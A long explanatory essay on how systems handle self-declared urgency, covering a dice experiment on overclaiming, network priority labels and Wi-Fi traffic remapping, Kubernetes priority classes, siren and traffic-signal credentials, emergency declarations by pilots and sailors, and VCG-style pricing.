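Exaggeration is easier to measure when researchers know what honest claims would total. In *Cheating on a Budget*, Ruffle and Zhang (2026) used dice to do this. They put 412 people into groups of four, and each person rolled a die in private. The roll was that person's rightful claim, in dollars, on a group budget, but people could report any number from 1 to 6, and nobody checked. Honest claims would total $14 per group on average.

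Some groups had $24, enough to pay everyone the maximum, and others had $17. In some groups everyone claimed at once, while in others they took turns and could see the earlier claims. If simultaneous claims came to more than $17, a computer picked people at random to receive nothing until the rest fitted the budget. When people took turns, anyone who claimed more than was left got nothing. After a single practice-free round, new groups played six rounds together. These are their average total claims over the six rounds:

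| | $24 budget | $17 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims at once | $18.3 | $17.3 |
| People take turns | $19.7 | $16.9 in a fixed order, $17.3 in a changing order |

People exaggerated in every version, but much less than self-interest alone predicts. With $24 to share, purely selfish players would all claim 6, for a total of $24. With $17 and simultaneous claims, they would still claim a total of $23, because the higher payment outweighs the risk of getting nothing. The results fit the earlier observation that some people dislike lying, though the stakes were only a few dollars.

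A tight budget reduced claims significantly when people took turns. When they claimed at the same time, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. With $24 available, people claimed more if they could see what others had taken, even though nobody's claim could reduce anyone else's pay. Ruffle and Zhang think seeing a large claim makes people feel freer to make one themselves.

When four people took turns claiming from $17, the first three received between $4.34 and $4.85 on average, and the fourth only a little over $2. In 33 of the 185 rounds in which between $1 and $5 was left for the fourth person, that person claimed more than the remainder and got nothing. Ruffle and Zhang call this a protest, but acknowledge that it could also be honesty, since someone who rolls a 4 with $1 left can report truthfully only by giving up the dollar. Most people took what they could get.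 When $1 was left, 25 of 41 claimed exactly 1, although only about seven would be expected to have rolled it. Many of them must have claimed less than their roll entitled them to, so even a modest claim may reflect what is available more than what someone is due.

When people claimed from the $17 budget at the same time, they lowered their claims by about 0.3 each after a round when the group had exceeded the budget. Chance may partly explain this, because groups are more likely to exceed the budget when they have rolled high numbers, and their next rolls will usually be lower. But people who described themselves as more willing to take risks claimed more in this version, which suggests that fear of getting nothing led the others to claim less.

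Ruffle and Zhang recommend collecting claims simultaneously, or at least hiding earlier ones. This wouldn't help in the two-agent example, because the agents already claim at the same time. They also risk nothing by claiming too much, unlike the people sharing $17.

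## How do computer networks treat data that labels itself urgent?

A computer network has no time to ask senders to justify their priority ratings, as the wartime boards could. Its routers, the devices that pass data from one link to the next, may have only millionths of a second to decide which piece of data goes first, and they have little information about its urgency beyond what the sender wrote on it.

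Data travels in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header. The header contains the sender's and receiver's addresses and a six-bit field for a **traffic class**, a label from 0 to 63 used to request a certain treatment, such as low delay. Custura, Fairhurst and Secchi (2023), in *Considerations for Assigning a New Recommended Differentiated Services Code Point (DSCP)*, explain that each network's operator decides which treatment goes with which label. Label 0, the default, gets "best effort" service, with no guarantee of when or whether the packet will arrive. Label 46 is a request for expedited forwarding, a class for traffic such as phone calls that suffers badly from delay.

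The label matters when packets reach a router faster than the next link can carry them. A router that ignores labels sends the waiting packets in order of arrival. One that uses labels sorts the packets into several queues and follows a rule for choosing which queue to send from, such as always emptying the phone-call queue first. The sender's software writes the label and can write 46 as easily as 0, so claiming urgency takes no extra effort.

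### Why wouldn't everyone ask for the best class?

In the mid-1990s, the Internet offered everyone the same best-effort service. Shenker (1995), in *Fundamental Design Issues for the Future Internet*, argued for adding better classes of service and illustrated their value with two senders that share a link. Each sends packets at random moments and uses a quarter of the link's capacity on average. Delay is measured in the time it takes to send an average packet. Sender A, which might be carrying a phone call, gets a value of 4 minus twice its average delay. Sender B, which might be carrying email, gets a value of 4 minus its average delay.

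| | A's delay | B's delay | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One queue for both | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A has priority | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| B has priority | 2.67 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Giving A priority raises the total by a third, and giving it to B lowers the total by a third. If the senders choose their own labels, B gains by asking for priority whether or not A does. When both ask, they are back in one queue. Compared with A alone having priority, B gains 0.67, A loses 1.33, and the total falls to 2, the same as with no classes. The two agents who always claim 9 are in the same position.

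Shenker expected this problem because he thought the informal conventions that had kept users considerate on a small Internet wouldn't be enough in a heavily used public network. If the network chose each application's class itself, it couldn't tell whether people were using a video program for a conversation, which needs low delay, or for a lecture, which doesn't. It would also serve new applications badly until it learned to recognise them. Shenker therefore preferred to let applications ask for a class, with some incentive to ask for the right one, such as a higher charge for better service or a quota for each institution.

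Another option is a faster link. In Shenker's example, a single queue on a link with one-sixteenth more capacity also produces a total of 2.67, though Shenker warned that more realistic applications would need far more extra capacity. Many links inside large networks are rarely full, so a false label gains almost nothing there, much as a high rating mattered less once American factories had enough steel.

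### Checking labels at the edge

The six-bit label is part of a design called Differentiated Services, which Blake and colleagues (1998) describe in *An Architecture for Differentiated Services*. They warn of "theft of service", in which someone gets better treatment by using a label they aren't entitled to. With enough falsely labelled packets, this becomes a denial-of-service attack, because those packets use up the capacity that other traffic needs.

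Networks guard against misuse of urgency labels by checking them at the border. When traffic enters a network, the first router compares its labels with the agreement that covers the sender. If a label isn't acceptable, the router either discards the packet or changes the label, for example to 0. Routers further inside can then rely on the labels without checking them again. The border router checks whether the sender is entitled to the label, not whether the data is urgent, so a customer whose contract allows some expedited traffic can use that allowance for a film download.

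These agreements usually cover neighbouring networks, but a packet may cross several networks that have no agreement with its sender. Blake and colleagues also let an operator erase labels from outgoing traffic if it doesn't know how the next network will treat them. Erasing, which engineers call bleaching, removes honest labels along with false ones. A phone call then waits behind downloads on every later link, including links whose operators would have given it priority.

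Custura and colleagues list seven ways routers altered labels in measurements made between 2017 and 2021. Some routers set the whole label to 0. Others cleared only the first three bits, which turns label 46 (101110 in binary) into 6 (000110), a label with no standard meaning. A router may clear those bits because it still follows the rules of an older labelling system, so this change often has nothing to do with theft. Someone who sees only the changed label generally can't tell why it changed.

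Barik and colleagues (2019), in *On the utility of unregulated IP DiffServ Code Point (DSCP) usage*, examined what happens when applications set labels without prior agreement. Routers often changed or erased the labels, but setting one rarely did harm. It also did little good in most places, because routers at only about 3% of more than 100,000 links treated data differently based on its label.

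Preseem's *A Small Study of DSCP Usage at US Regional Providers* (2025) found that the vast majority of traffic at six Internet providers carried label 0. This could mean that senders never set a label or that some network had erased it. Erasure also gives senders less reason to set a label in the first place. The evidence on erasure is thinner than its frequent citation suggests. In a discussion of standards for browser-based calls, Hancke (2025) pointed out that one much-cited study used 160 test clients and 34 servers for the older version of the Internet protocol, and fewer for the newer one.

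The two bits next to the label survive much more often than the label does. *Endpoint support*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, reports that these bits were erased on 4.3% of more than 52 million traced paths to servers. The bits signal congestion and traditionally gave nobody priority, so operators may have had less reason to clear them.

Fear of theft is one reason traffic classes didn't spread across the Internet. *RD Network Services* (2008) also cites economics, because the Internet has thousands of owners with separate interests. A new service has to give providers and users a reason to adopt it while much of the network still doesn't support it.

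### False labels on Wi-Fi

On Wi-Fi, labels have an effect even without agreements between networks. Devices, or stations, share a radio channel, and each station's own software decides how hard it competes for the next chance to send. Wi-Fi has four levels of competition, called access categories. Szott and Konorski (2018), in *Traffic Remapping Attacks in Ad Hoc Networks*, give these settings for one common type of Wi-Fi:

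| Access category | Fixed wait | Random extra wait, first try | Random extra wait, after repeated collisions | Turn on the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 2 slots | up to 7 slots | up to 15 | up to 3 ms |
| Video | 2 slots | up to 15 slots | up to 31 | up to 1.5 ms |
| Best effort | 3 slots | up to 31 slots | up to 1,023 | one frame |
| Background | 7 slots | up to 31 slots | up to 1,023 | one frame |

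A Wi-Fi station waits for the channel to fall silent, waits a further fixed time, and then counts down a random number of slots, which are very short units of time. The station that finishes first sends. On a first try, voice traffic waits 5.5 slots on average and best-effort traffic 18.5, so voice usually goes first. Voice traffic can then send for up to 3 ms, while best-effort traffic has to compete again after each frame, as a packet sent over Wi-Fi is called.

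Most current Wi-Fi equipment picks a packet's category from the first three bits of its label. Konorski and Szott (2014), in *Discouraging Traffic Remapping Attacks in Local Ad Hoc Networks*, describe how a selfish user can exploit this by using ordinary packet-editing software to relabel a download as a phone call, so that the Wi-Fi card puts it in the voice category. They call this a **traffic remapping attack**. The user doesn't need to tamper with the card or its driver, and the false label may also get the download better treatment on later links.

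False priority labels can do a lot of harm. In *Selfish Attacks in Two-hop IEEE 802.11 Relay Networks*, Szott and Konorski (2017) simulated a station that relays a neighbour's voice-class traffic to an access point, the device that connects a Wi-Fi network to the Internet. When the relay labelled its own best-effort traffic as voice and the neighbour's traffic as best effort, the neighbour lost 90% of its throughput, and its delay exceeded the recommended 100 ms. Most of the other attacks, some of which changed waiting times instead of labels, reduced the neighbour's throughput by 30% to 50% but kept its delay under 100 ms.

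Szott and Konorski call attacks that stay within the delay limit harmless. That is reasonable for a phone call, which needs little capacity but can't tolerate long delays. It would be strange to call an attack harmless if the neighbour were sending high-definition video and lost half its throughput.

A station that falsely claims priority doesn't always benefit, even without a penalty. In 2018 simulations of chains of stations, a station that promoted its own traffic did worse than an honest one when the data had to cross four or more links, because its packets competed more with each other along the way. It could still gain by demoting the traffic it relayed.

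### Can the other stations punish a false label?

Konorski and Szott proposed a defence that works without a central manager and without identifying each station. An honest station that gets unsatisfactory service adds a warning to its packets. If the service doesn't improve, the station inspects the traffic it overhears for downloads labelled as voice, and jams them.

In Konorski and Szott's 2014 analysis, a station gains from falsely labelling its data as urgent only when this harms no one. If honest stations still get the quality they need, they send no warnings, and the cheat keeps its gain. If they don't, they warn that they will jam the cheat, and selfish stations learn from experience that cheating is counterproductive. The result holds under assumptions that Konorski and Szott call realistic. The assumption that the threat is credible needed a separate proof, because jamming uses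 the honest station's own power and processing time, so a cheat may doubt that the station will do it.

In *Credibility of Threats to Jam Anonymous Traffic Remapping Attacks in Ad Hoc WLANs*, Konorski and Szott (2017) gave that proof by modelling the dispute as a war of attrition. In each period of the first phase, the cheat decides whether to stop and the honest station decides whether to start jamming. Once jamming starts, each side loses something while it waits for the other to give up.

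To illustrate the formulas, suppose an honest best-effort station gets 1 unit of throughput per period, a false label raises this to 3, and jamming cuts it to 0. After each period there is a 90% chance that the session continues, so an honest session is worth 10 units. When jamming begins, there is a 20% chance that the frustrated user abandons the session and loses those 10 units, an expected loss of 2. Cheating for one more period without being jammed gains 2. If the honest station jams with probability 1/2 in each period, the gain and the loss cancel out, and cheating does no better on average than honesty.

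The proof assumes that both sides are rational and know each other's payoffs, that all the stations can hear each other, and that honest stations can recognise and completely block false voice traffic. It also assumes that users have some chance of giving up in the first jammed period. Without that risk, a cheat would lose nothing by cheating until the jamming started and then behaving honestly.

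Even then, the deterrent is fairly weak. At the equilibrium, cheating is no better than honesty but isn't necessarily worse, so a station that doesn't mind risk has little reason to stop cheating. The model also treats all the honest stations as one player, so it leaves out each station's temptation to let others do the jamming.

False labels are also hard to recognise. Szott and Konorski note that encryption can defeat the simpler methods of telling a download from a call, although statistical methods based on packet sizes may still work. Punishing a cheat can also help it. In their simulations, a cheat that had promoted its own traffic sometimes gained throughput when the receiving station withheld some of the acknowledgements that confirm a packet's arrival. Limiting the cheat's sending rate was much more predictable.

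### Ranking one's own requests

Web browsers declare urgency too, but mainly to put their own requests in order. They fetch pages using HTTP, and RFC 9218, a 2022 Internet standard for that protocol, defines an "urgency" parameter. A browser can give each request a value from 0 (most urgent) to 7 (least urgent), with 3 as the default. It might mark a page's text and layout as more urgent than the photographs at the bottom. The server can use these values to decide what to send first, but it doesn't have to.

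A browser gains nothing by marking every request 0, the most urgent level. Suppose it has two requests, with urgencies of 9 and 1 on the scale of the two-agent example, and the server can send only one first. If the browser labels them honestly, it avoids a loss of 9. If it labels both 0, the server may have to pick at random, and the browser then avoids a loss of only 5 on average. Similarly, the seller with two goods could credibly say which was better because a claim in favour of one was a claim against the other.

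Urgency values work only for ranking one client's requests against each other. RFC 9218 notes that HTTP normally leaves fairness between connections to the software layer below it, which divides capacity without looking at urgency. But an intermediary, such as a company's web gateway, may combine many users' requests into one connection. The server then compares different users' urgency values, and in the worst case one user gets nothing until the server has finished with another. The standard suggests that a server that knows about the intermediary could share its capacity among the responses, for example by sending a piece of each in turn.

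### Low delay with a drawback

A network can also make a low-delay class unattractive to traffic that doesn't need it, because much of the delay on a home connection comes from the traffic itself. A large download keeps speeding up until it exceeds the link's capacity and a queue forms. A phone call sends small packets at a steady pace and adds almost nothing to the queue, but it still has to wait in it.

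White, Fossati and Geib (2026), in *A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services*, define a class of traffic, marked with label 45, that routers put in its own queue without giving that queue priority over the ordinary one. The label is for traffic that flows smoothly and uses no more than about 1% of a typical connection's capacity, or 500 kilobits per second where 50 megabits per second is typical. The standard recommends that the separate queue hold at most 10 ms of data, while ordinary queues often hold 100 ms or more.

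A download that uses label 45 soon overfills the short queue, and the router discards the excess or moves it to the ordinary queue, which may make it arrive out of order. Both the download and the call therefore do better with honest labels. The label describes how the traffic behaves, which a router can observe, rather than how much anyone needs it.

As in the two-agent example, a penalty that applies only to false claims can keep senders honest even if none of them ever incurs it. Such a penalty is usually hard to arrange, but here it comes from the length of the queue.

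The method depends on urgent traffic being light. A sensor that reports the temperature once a minute can use label 45 without any drawback, even though its reports aren't urgent, but it sends so little data that it delays almost no one. Unneeded priority would matter a great deal at the robots' doorway, because the robot with the soup takes as long to pass through as the robot with the inhaler.

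Some traffic is both heavy and urgent, such as a live video feed that a surgeon uses to operate from a distance. A newer system called L4S, for "low latency, low loss and scalable throughput", can serve it if the sender quickly makes small, frequent changes in speed. Routers signal when to adjust by marking packets at the first sign of a queue. De Schepper, Albisser and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Queue Coupled AQM*, tested the system on home broadband equipment and found typical queuing delays of 0.1 to 0.3 ms, with 99% below 2 ms. L4S and ordinary traffic have separate queues but share the same capacity, so the router marks L4S packets more aggressively to stop their senders from crowding out the others.

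IETF's draft guide for Internet providers, *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment* (2026), contrasts dual queue networking with older systems that gave some traffic priority and then policed how much of it there was. Briscoe and White (2026) say in *The DOCSIS Queue Protection Algorithm to Preserve Low Latency* that senders create low delay by sending smoothly, rather than receiving it from the network. Conventional downloads need a queue to make full use of the link, so their senders have no incentive to use one that is always nearly empty.

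### Is the drawback enough?

One argument for policing is that not everyone acts out of self-interest. A programming error can put a download in the short queue, and an attacker may put one there deliberately to disrupt other people's calls. White and colleagues concede that incentives don't protect against either. When the short queue overflows, its other users' packets also get lost or delayed.

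Self-interest may not be a complete safeguard either. White and colleagues describe heavy traffic that builds a queue without overfilling it. This traffic gets the low delay and low loss of the special queue while making other traffic there wait. They say that routers "should" be able to detect and remove such traffic. In Internet standards, "should" means a strong recommendation, not an absolute requirement. They warn that routers without this protection may be suitable only for places such as an office network, where an administrator controls the labels.

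Briscoe and White explain the protection used in cable broadband. It gives each flow of packets a score for its share of the blame for queuing:

1. When a packet arrives, the algorithm multiplies its size by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the delay in the queue, and adds the result to the flow's score.
2. The score drains away at a constant rate, by default about 4 megabits per second, because even well-behaved fast traffic causes a little congestion.
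3. If the delay exceeds 1 ms, the algorithm compares the score with a limit, which becomes stricter as the delay grows. At 2 ms, the limit is half of what it was at 1 ms.
4. Packets from a flow above the limit go to the ordinary queue.

A phone call sends so little data that its score stays near zero even when the queue is long. The score estimates the flow's externality, the delay it imposes on others, an idea Briscoe and White say they took from economics. An economist might charge the sender for this delay, whereas the cable modem just moves the sender's packets. The algorithm doesn't need to know what the packets contain, so encryption doesn't hinder it as it does Wi-Fi stations trying to recognise downloads.

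The drawback can disappear on equipment that predates the design. Existing Wi-Fi devices generally put label 45 in the video category, so data with that label gets real priority without the short queue or the protection. White and colleagues chose the number anyway because most of this equipment would otherwise have mixed the calls with the downloads. They argue that the choice creates no new incentive to mislabel data on the Wi-Fi network, where devices can already use any of 31 other labels that get priority.

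For traffic from outside, the recommendation is that the Internet provider erase the label or police the labeled traffic before passing it to a network that may mishandle it. For example, the provider could limit all traffic with label 45 to about 5% of the connection's capacity. Erasing the label is safest for the receiving network, but it also removes the label's benefit in every network further along.

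A network can give a low-delay queue priority and still protect ordinary traffic if it caps how much the queue carries. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (2026) tested this on a link of 1,000 megabits per second, with the low-delay L4S queue capped at 200. When L4S senders tried to send up to 300, routers marked their packets and the senders slowed down. Ordinary traffic kept about 800 megabits per second, with an average queuing delay of around 10 ms. The cap doesn't protect L4S users from each other.

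### Limiting who may claim

In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a shared group of computers, high priority has no such drawback. A high-priority program goes ahead of others in the queue for computing power. If the computers are full, Kubernetes can also shut down lower-priority programs to make room for it. Users would therefore like high priority for any program worth running.

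In Kubernetes, administrators define priority classes, each with a name and a number, and users name a class when they submit a program. The Kubernetes documentation warns that an untrusted user could choose the highest class and push out everyone else's work. To prevent this, it suggests limiting how much each group of users may run in a given class. An administrator can also make Kubernetes reject programs in a high class unless the group has a quota for it.

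The system checks whether the user has permission to claim high priority, as routers do with labels at a network's border. A team with a quota of ten high-priority programs can use it on ten trivial ones, but then it has none left for an emergency.

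## What keeps everyone from using a siren?

A siren claims the highest priority on the road, and strangers obey it at once without checking. A driver who hears one can't tell whether the ambulance behind is responding to an emergency, but section 21806 of the California Vehicle Code still requires the driver to pull over to the right-hand edge and stop until it has passed. Sounding a siren takes no more effort than labelling a download as a phone call, so the effort alone wouldn't keep drivers in a hurry from using one.

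Few people use a siren, because the law restricts who may have one. The siren therefore serves as a **credential**, proof from an authority that the holder may claim a given priority. Kubernetes can check each user's permission to claim high priority, but other drivers on the road must rely on the lights and sound.

### Who may use a siren, and when?

Under section 27002 of the California Vehicle Code, only an authorised emergency vehicle may carry a siren. Some vehicles qualify through a permit from the California Highway Patrol, which screens applicants and inspects their vehicles. Under the 2011 text of section 2416, the patrol could issue a permit only after finding that the vehicle answered emergency calls. The patrol's commissioner can suspend or revoke a permit under section 2417 if the vehicle breaks the rules.

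Section 21055 exempts a driver with the right to carry a siren from most traffic rules during an emergency call, a rescue or a chase, but only if the vehicle shows a red light and the driver sounds the siren as reasonably necessary. Sounding it at any other time is illegal. Section 21056 still requires driving with "due regard for the safety of all persons" and doesn't protect anyone who uses the exemption arbitrarily. CACI, California's standard civil jury instructions, cites court rulings that under these two sections, speeding to an emergency isn't negligent in itself, but doing it without due regard for others can be.

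In Britain, *The Road Vehicles Lighting Regulations 1989* similarly ban blue warning beacons on all but emergency and special-forces vehicles. The ban also covers anything that resembles a beacon, whether or not it works, so the police don't have to catch the driver using it. In *Comply with road safety regulations*, the National Fire Chiefs Council explains that trained emergency drivers may ignore speed limits and red lights but must still obey the laws against careless and dangerous driving.

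These rules shut out some real emergencies. According to the NFCC, the exemptions don't cover on-call firefighters driving to the station to join their crew. A parent rushing a choking child to hospital has no right to a siren either, because other drivers couldn't tell that parent from someone late for work.

Some drivers fit the lights anyway. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), in *How to stay compliant with aftermarket light products* (2026), reports a "concerning increase" in blue beacons on lorries and warns that offenders face a fine and points on their licence. A delivery driver replied that pedestrians used to ignore the lorry's reversing lights and buzzer, but stopped once it had flashing blue lights. The driver seems genuinely concerned about safety, but the blue lights worked only because so few other vehicles have them. California's section 30 instead recommends flashing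 amber lights for vehicles that create a hazard but aren't on emergency service.

A credential for claiming high urgency helps only if its holders are urgent more often than other agents. In the two-agent example, suppose an authority lets only one agent, chosen at random, claim 9. That agent always claims 9 and goes first, so the average yield is its average urgency, 1/4 × 9 + 3/4 × 1 = 3, the same as with a coin toss. If the holder instead has urgency 9 half the time and the other agent never does, the yield is 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 1 = 5, compared with 3 for a coin toss.

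In that case, the holder can claim 9 every time without making the order worse, because the other agent never has a more urgent need. But when two holders meet, the credential doesn't distinguish them, and each has the same reason to exaggerate as the original two agents.

### Ambulances for hire

The right to use a siren can be valuable enough to rent out. In 2013, The World relayed press reports that wealthy Muscovites were hiring "ambulance-taxis", some at more than $200 an hour, to get through traffic jams. An unnamed law enforcement source told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that officers had stopped one for breaking traffic rules and found an interior like a limousine's. Police were looking for others. A single anonymous account of one vehicle is thin evidence and doesn't show how common the practice was.

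The evidence from Tehran is better. The New York Times (2019) reported that a famous footballer had phoned a private ambulance centre and offered the equivalent of a teacher's monthly salary to hire an ambulance for a day of errands. Tehran's traffic could turn a ten-minute ride into a two-hour one. Mahmoud Rahimi, the head of one ambulance company, said actors and athletes made such requests and that the company refused them. Other companies evidently accepted, and their customers included private tutors hurrying between lessons.

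The practice was already illegal. Radio Farda reported that Iranian rules barred ambulances from travelling without a dated medical assignment or a patient on board. Tehran's prosecutor-general ordered an end to the abuse, but Mojtaba Lohrasbi, the head of the country's private ambulance services, said the police were too busy to stop the offenders. He also said the problem was less serious than some people claimed.

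Tehran's private ambulances were real ambulances with genuine credentials. The authorities had approved the vehicles and their operators, but relied on the operators to use the sirens only for patients. An operator who misused the siren kept the whole fee unless someone checked the trip.

### Do ambulance crews use the siren too often?

In 2018, US ambulance crews used lights and sirens on the way to 85.8% of nearly 6 million emergency calls in one company's national database. Only 6.9% of the calls led to a potentially life-saving intervention, even under a broad definition that counted warning the hospital about a critical patient. So at most about 8% of the responses with sirens led to such an intervention.

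Not all of the other 92% were false claims. Crews set off before seeing the patient, and even for cardiac arrest, only 45% of calls led to such an intervention. Some of the other patients may also have needed to reach a hospital quickly, though the crew could do little for them on the spot.

Better evidence of overuse comes from ambulance services that cut back. Some agencies use lights and sirens in only 20% to 33% of responses to medical calls, with no discernible harm to patients, according to the *Joint Statement on Lights & Siren Vehicle Operations* (2022), which Kupas, Zavadsky and colleagues wrote for US and international associations of emergency doctors, ambulance services and fire chiefs. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, but responding without lights and sirens adds little delay. In more than a dozen studies, the average time they saved ranged from 42 seconds to 3.8 minutes.

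Sirens also come with a higher risk of crashes. In US records for 2016, crashes delayed 5.4 of every 100,000 ambulances responding with lights and sirens, and 4.6 of every 100,000 without. With a patient on board, the rates were 17.1 with lights and sirens and 7.0 without. After adjustment for other differences, lights and sirens were associated with 1.5 times the odds of a crash on the way to a patient and 2.9 times the odds on the way to hospital. The absolute risk is small, roughly one extra crash for every 10,000 patients carried with sirens, but many of those patients gain nothing from the speed. These figures omit crashes that an ambulance causes among other vehicles. Kupas and colleagues cite a survey that estimated about four of those for every crash involving an emergency vehicle.

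Crews and their employers may have much the same motive as the wartime officials who rated everything A-1, since a late ambulance attracts more blame than an unnecessary siren. Response-time targets in an ambulance service's contract add to the pressure. Kupas and colleagues recommend setting different time targets for different levels of medical urgency and judging services mainly by quality of care. They also want dispatchers to sort calls using a standard procedure, so that the crew doesn't decide alone.

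Dispatchers in South Dakota rarely seem to sort calls by priority. The priority code field was blank in 98.8% of the records in Healthcare Strategists' *Ambulance Provider Data Comparison* (2026), although some dispatchers may have sorted calls without recording the result. Crews there used lights and sirens in 80.8% of responses and 59.2% of transports in 2025, and Healthcare Strategists suggested that the lack of sorting was a likely reason for the high rate in responses.

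A siren can convey some information even when crews use it often. Wham, Nicke and colleagues (2026) studied 3,161 stroke patients in two US states in *Prehospital Use of Lights and Sirens in Stroke*. Crews used lights and sirens for three-quarters of the patients, whose strokes were more severe, with a median score of 8 on a standard scale, against 3 for the rest. After adjustment for severity and for whether the crew had alerted the hospital, these patients had a brain scan about 10 minutes after arrival, compared with 20 minutes for the others. Wham and colleagues think hospital staff may take the siren as a sign of urgency.

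The faster scans didn't lead to significantly faster treatment or better outcomes, though few of the patients had the treatments in question. If crews used sirens for every patient, hospital staff would also lose this clue. Alerting the hospital in advance was associated with a 31% shorter wait for a scan, and crews can do that without using a siren.

### Turning traffic lights green

An emergency vehicle can also claim priority electronically. Many traffic signals have a receiver that detects infrared flashes from an approaching fire engine or ambulance and turns the light green, which engineers call **signal pre-emption**. Older receivers respond to any light that flashes at the right rate, so a cheap transmitter works just as well in a private car, even though a person might notice that the car isn't an emergency vehicle.

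In 2005, the United States made it a federal crime to sell or use these transmitters without authority. Under section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly sells one to an unqualified user faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both. An unqualified user who operates one without authority faces up to six months in prison. The ban covers any mechanism that can change a traffic signal's timing. It is stricter than Britain's rules on blue lights. DVSA told the delivery driver that those lights may be legal to buy but not to use on the road.

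A qualified user doesn't need to have an emergency. The federal definition covers employees of public agencies or legally authorised companies who work in transit and maintenance, as well as in fire, police and ambulance services. California's section 21464 likewise lets public transit vehicles carry the transmitters, so a bus that is running late can lawfully have equipment for changing traffic lights.

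### What does a signed request prove?

Newer systems send the request by radio with a digital signature, a code that the vehicle's computer calculates from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the message since. In the United States, a standard called SAE J2735 defines the messages and another, IEEE 1609.2, the signatures. A request from an ambulance would work roughly like this:

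1. Before the trip, a certificate authority issues the ambulance a certificate. This is a signed file with the ambulance's public key, an expiry date and the roles it may claim.
2. Near the junction, the ambulance receives a broadcast map of the lanes. Its computer prepares a request that gives its role, the lane it is in, the lane it wants to leave by and its expected time of arrival.
3. The computer signs the request and sends it with the certificate.
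4. A roadside unit checks the signature, confirms that the certificate is valid and comes from a trusted authority, and looks for "ambulance" among the permitted roles. If the role is missing, the unit rejects the request.
5. The signal controller follows the city's rules. It may hold a green light, cut short the green for the cross street, or refuse because it has already granted another vehicle's request.
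6. The roadside unit broadcasts the decision. Once the ambulance is through, it can cancel the request.

The signature and certificate show that the request came from a device with permission to claim the role of ambulance, but not that there is an emergency. One of Tehran's rented ambulances would have passed every check if it had carried this equipment. The message format has an optional field for rating the request's importance from 1 to 14, but the signature doesn't show whether the rating is true. If two ambulances approach from different streets, their certificates are equally good, so the controller has to rank them in some other way, such as by time of arrival.

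Signatures do make it easier to check claims later, because a city can compare the requests with the dispatcher's log. If an ambulance asked for forty green lights on a day with two emergency calls, its operator would have to explain the requests.

### Emergencies that anyone may declare

Ships and aircraft need no special credential to declare an emergency. Anyone in grave and imminent danger at sea can call "mayday" on the radio, and ships in a position to help are legally required to do it. Rescuers answer first and investigate afterwards, because people could die if a real call is ignored. If ignoring a real call is a thousand times worse than answering a false one, rescuers should answer as long as more than about one call in a thousand is real.

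A false mayday usually gains the caller nothing, because a sailor who isn't in trouble doesn't need rescuing. Some people make hoax calls anyway. In the United States, knowingly sending the Coast Guard a false distress message is a felony, and the caller is liable for the cost of the response.

Pilots have more to gain from a false emergency, because an aircraft that declares a fuel emergency lands ahead of others circling the airport. But pilots can also understate how urgent their situation is. In January 1990, the crew of Avianca Flight 52 told controllers near New York that they were running out of fuel and asked for "priority", but never declared an emergency. The controllers didn't treat the situation as an emergency, and the plane ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

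International rules now give pilots two fixed phrases, both tied to the amount of fuel left. "Minimum fuel" means that any further delay could force the aircraft to land with less than its final reserve, which for a jet is 30 minutes of fuel. The phrase warns the controller but doesn't give the aircraft priority. A pilot who calculates that the aircraft will land with less than the reserve must declare "mayday fuel", and controllers then let it land first.

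Investigators can check this claim afterwards by measuring the fuel left in the tanks. US controllers can also require a detailed report within 48 hours from any pilot they gave priority in an emergency. Pilots are easy to identify and can lose their licences, and they declare emergencies far less often than city drivers are in a hurry, so letting anyone claim priority and checking later would be much harder on ordinary roads.

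The fuel gauge shows whether the emergency was real but not whether the airline could have avoided it. An airline that carries less spare fuel to save weight can expect to declare more emergencies, all of them genuine, and each one makes other aircraft wait.

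## Can a price make agents tell the truth about urgency?

Suppose an agent's urgency is the most it would pay to avoid waiting, and each agent in the two-agent example pays a fee whenever it claims 9. Claiming 9 instead of 1 is worth 0.5 to an agent with urgency 1 and 4.5 to an agent with urgency 9, so any fee between those amounts keeps both honest, just as making the claim use up time or battery did.

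Unlike lost time or battery, though, a fee doesn't destroy anything. Each agent could pay its fee to the other. What an agent receives would then depend only on the other's claim, so it would have the same reasons to be honest. On average, each would receive as much as it paid, and together they would keep the full yield of 4.5.

The hard part is choosing the fee, because whoever sets it needs a rough idea of what urgent and ordinary agents stand to lose. If the fee is 2, agents claim 9 whenever their urgency is above 4. If all urgencies were a hundred times larger, every agent would pay the fee, and if they were a tenth as large, none would.

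### Paying for the loss imposed on others

Another approach is to let the claims set the price. Under the **pivot payment**, the agent that goes first pays an amount equal to the loss that the other agent claims to suffer by waiting, which is the externality here. The agent that waits pays nothing. Economists also call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, after the three people who developed the idea between 1961 and 1973.

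The table gives an agent's average result, meaning the loss it avoids minus what it pays.

| Own urgency | Other's claim | Result of claiming 1 | Result of claiming 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 1/2 × (1 − 9) = −4 |
| 9 | 1 | 1/2 × (9 − 1) = 4 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 1/2 × (9 − 9) = 0 |

An agent never does better by lying than by telling the truth, and in the two middle rows it does worse. Its claim affects whether it goes first but not the price, which is the other agent's claim. It therefore wants to go first only if its own urgency is at least as high as that price, and an honest claim gives this result. The argument works for any urgencies, so the designer doesn't have to know how large or how common they are.

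However, honest agents pay 1.5 in an average round, which leaves them 3 of the 4.5, the same as with a coin toss. Urgent agents do better (6 on average instead of 4.5), and less urgent agents do worse (0 instead of 0.5). Whether the agents benefit as a group depends on where the money goes. It can't simply go to the agent that waits. If agents could claim any number, one with urgency 1 that expected to lose to a 9 could claim 8 and collect 8. The money could instead pay for a wider doorway, or go to agents that weren't involved in that round.

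### What should priority in a queue cost?

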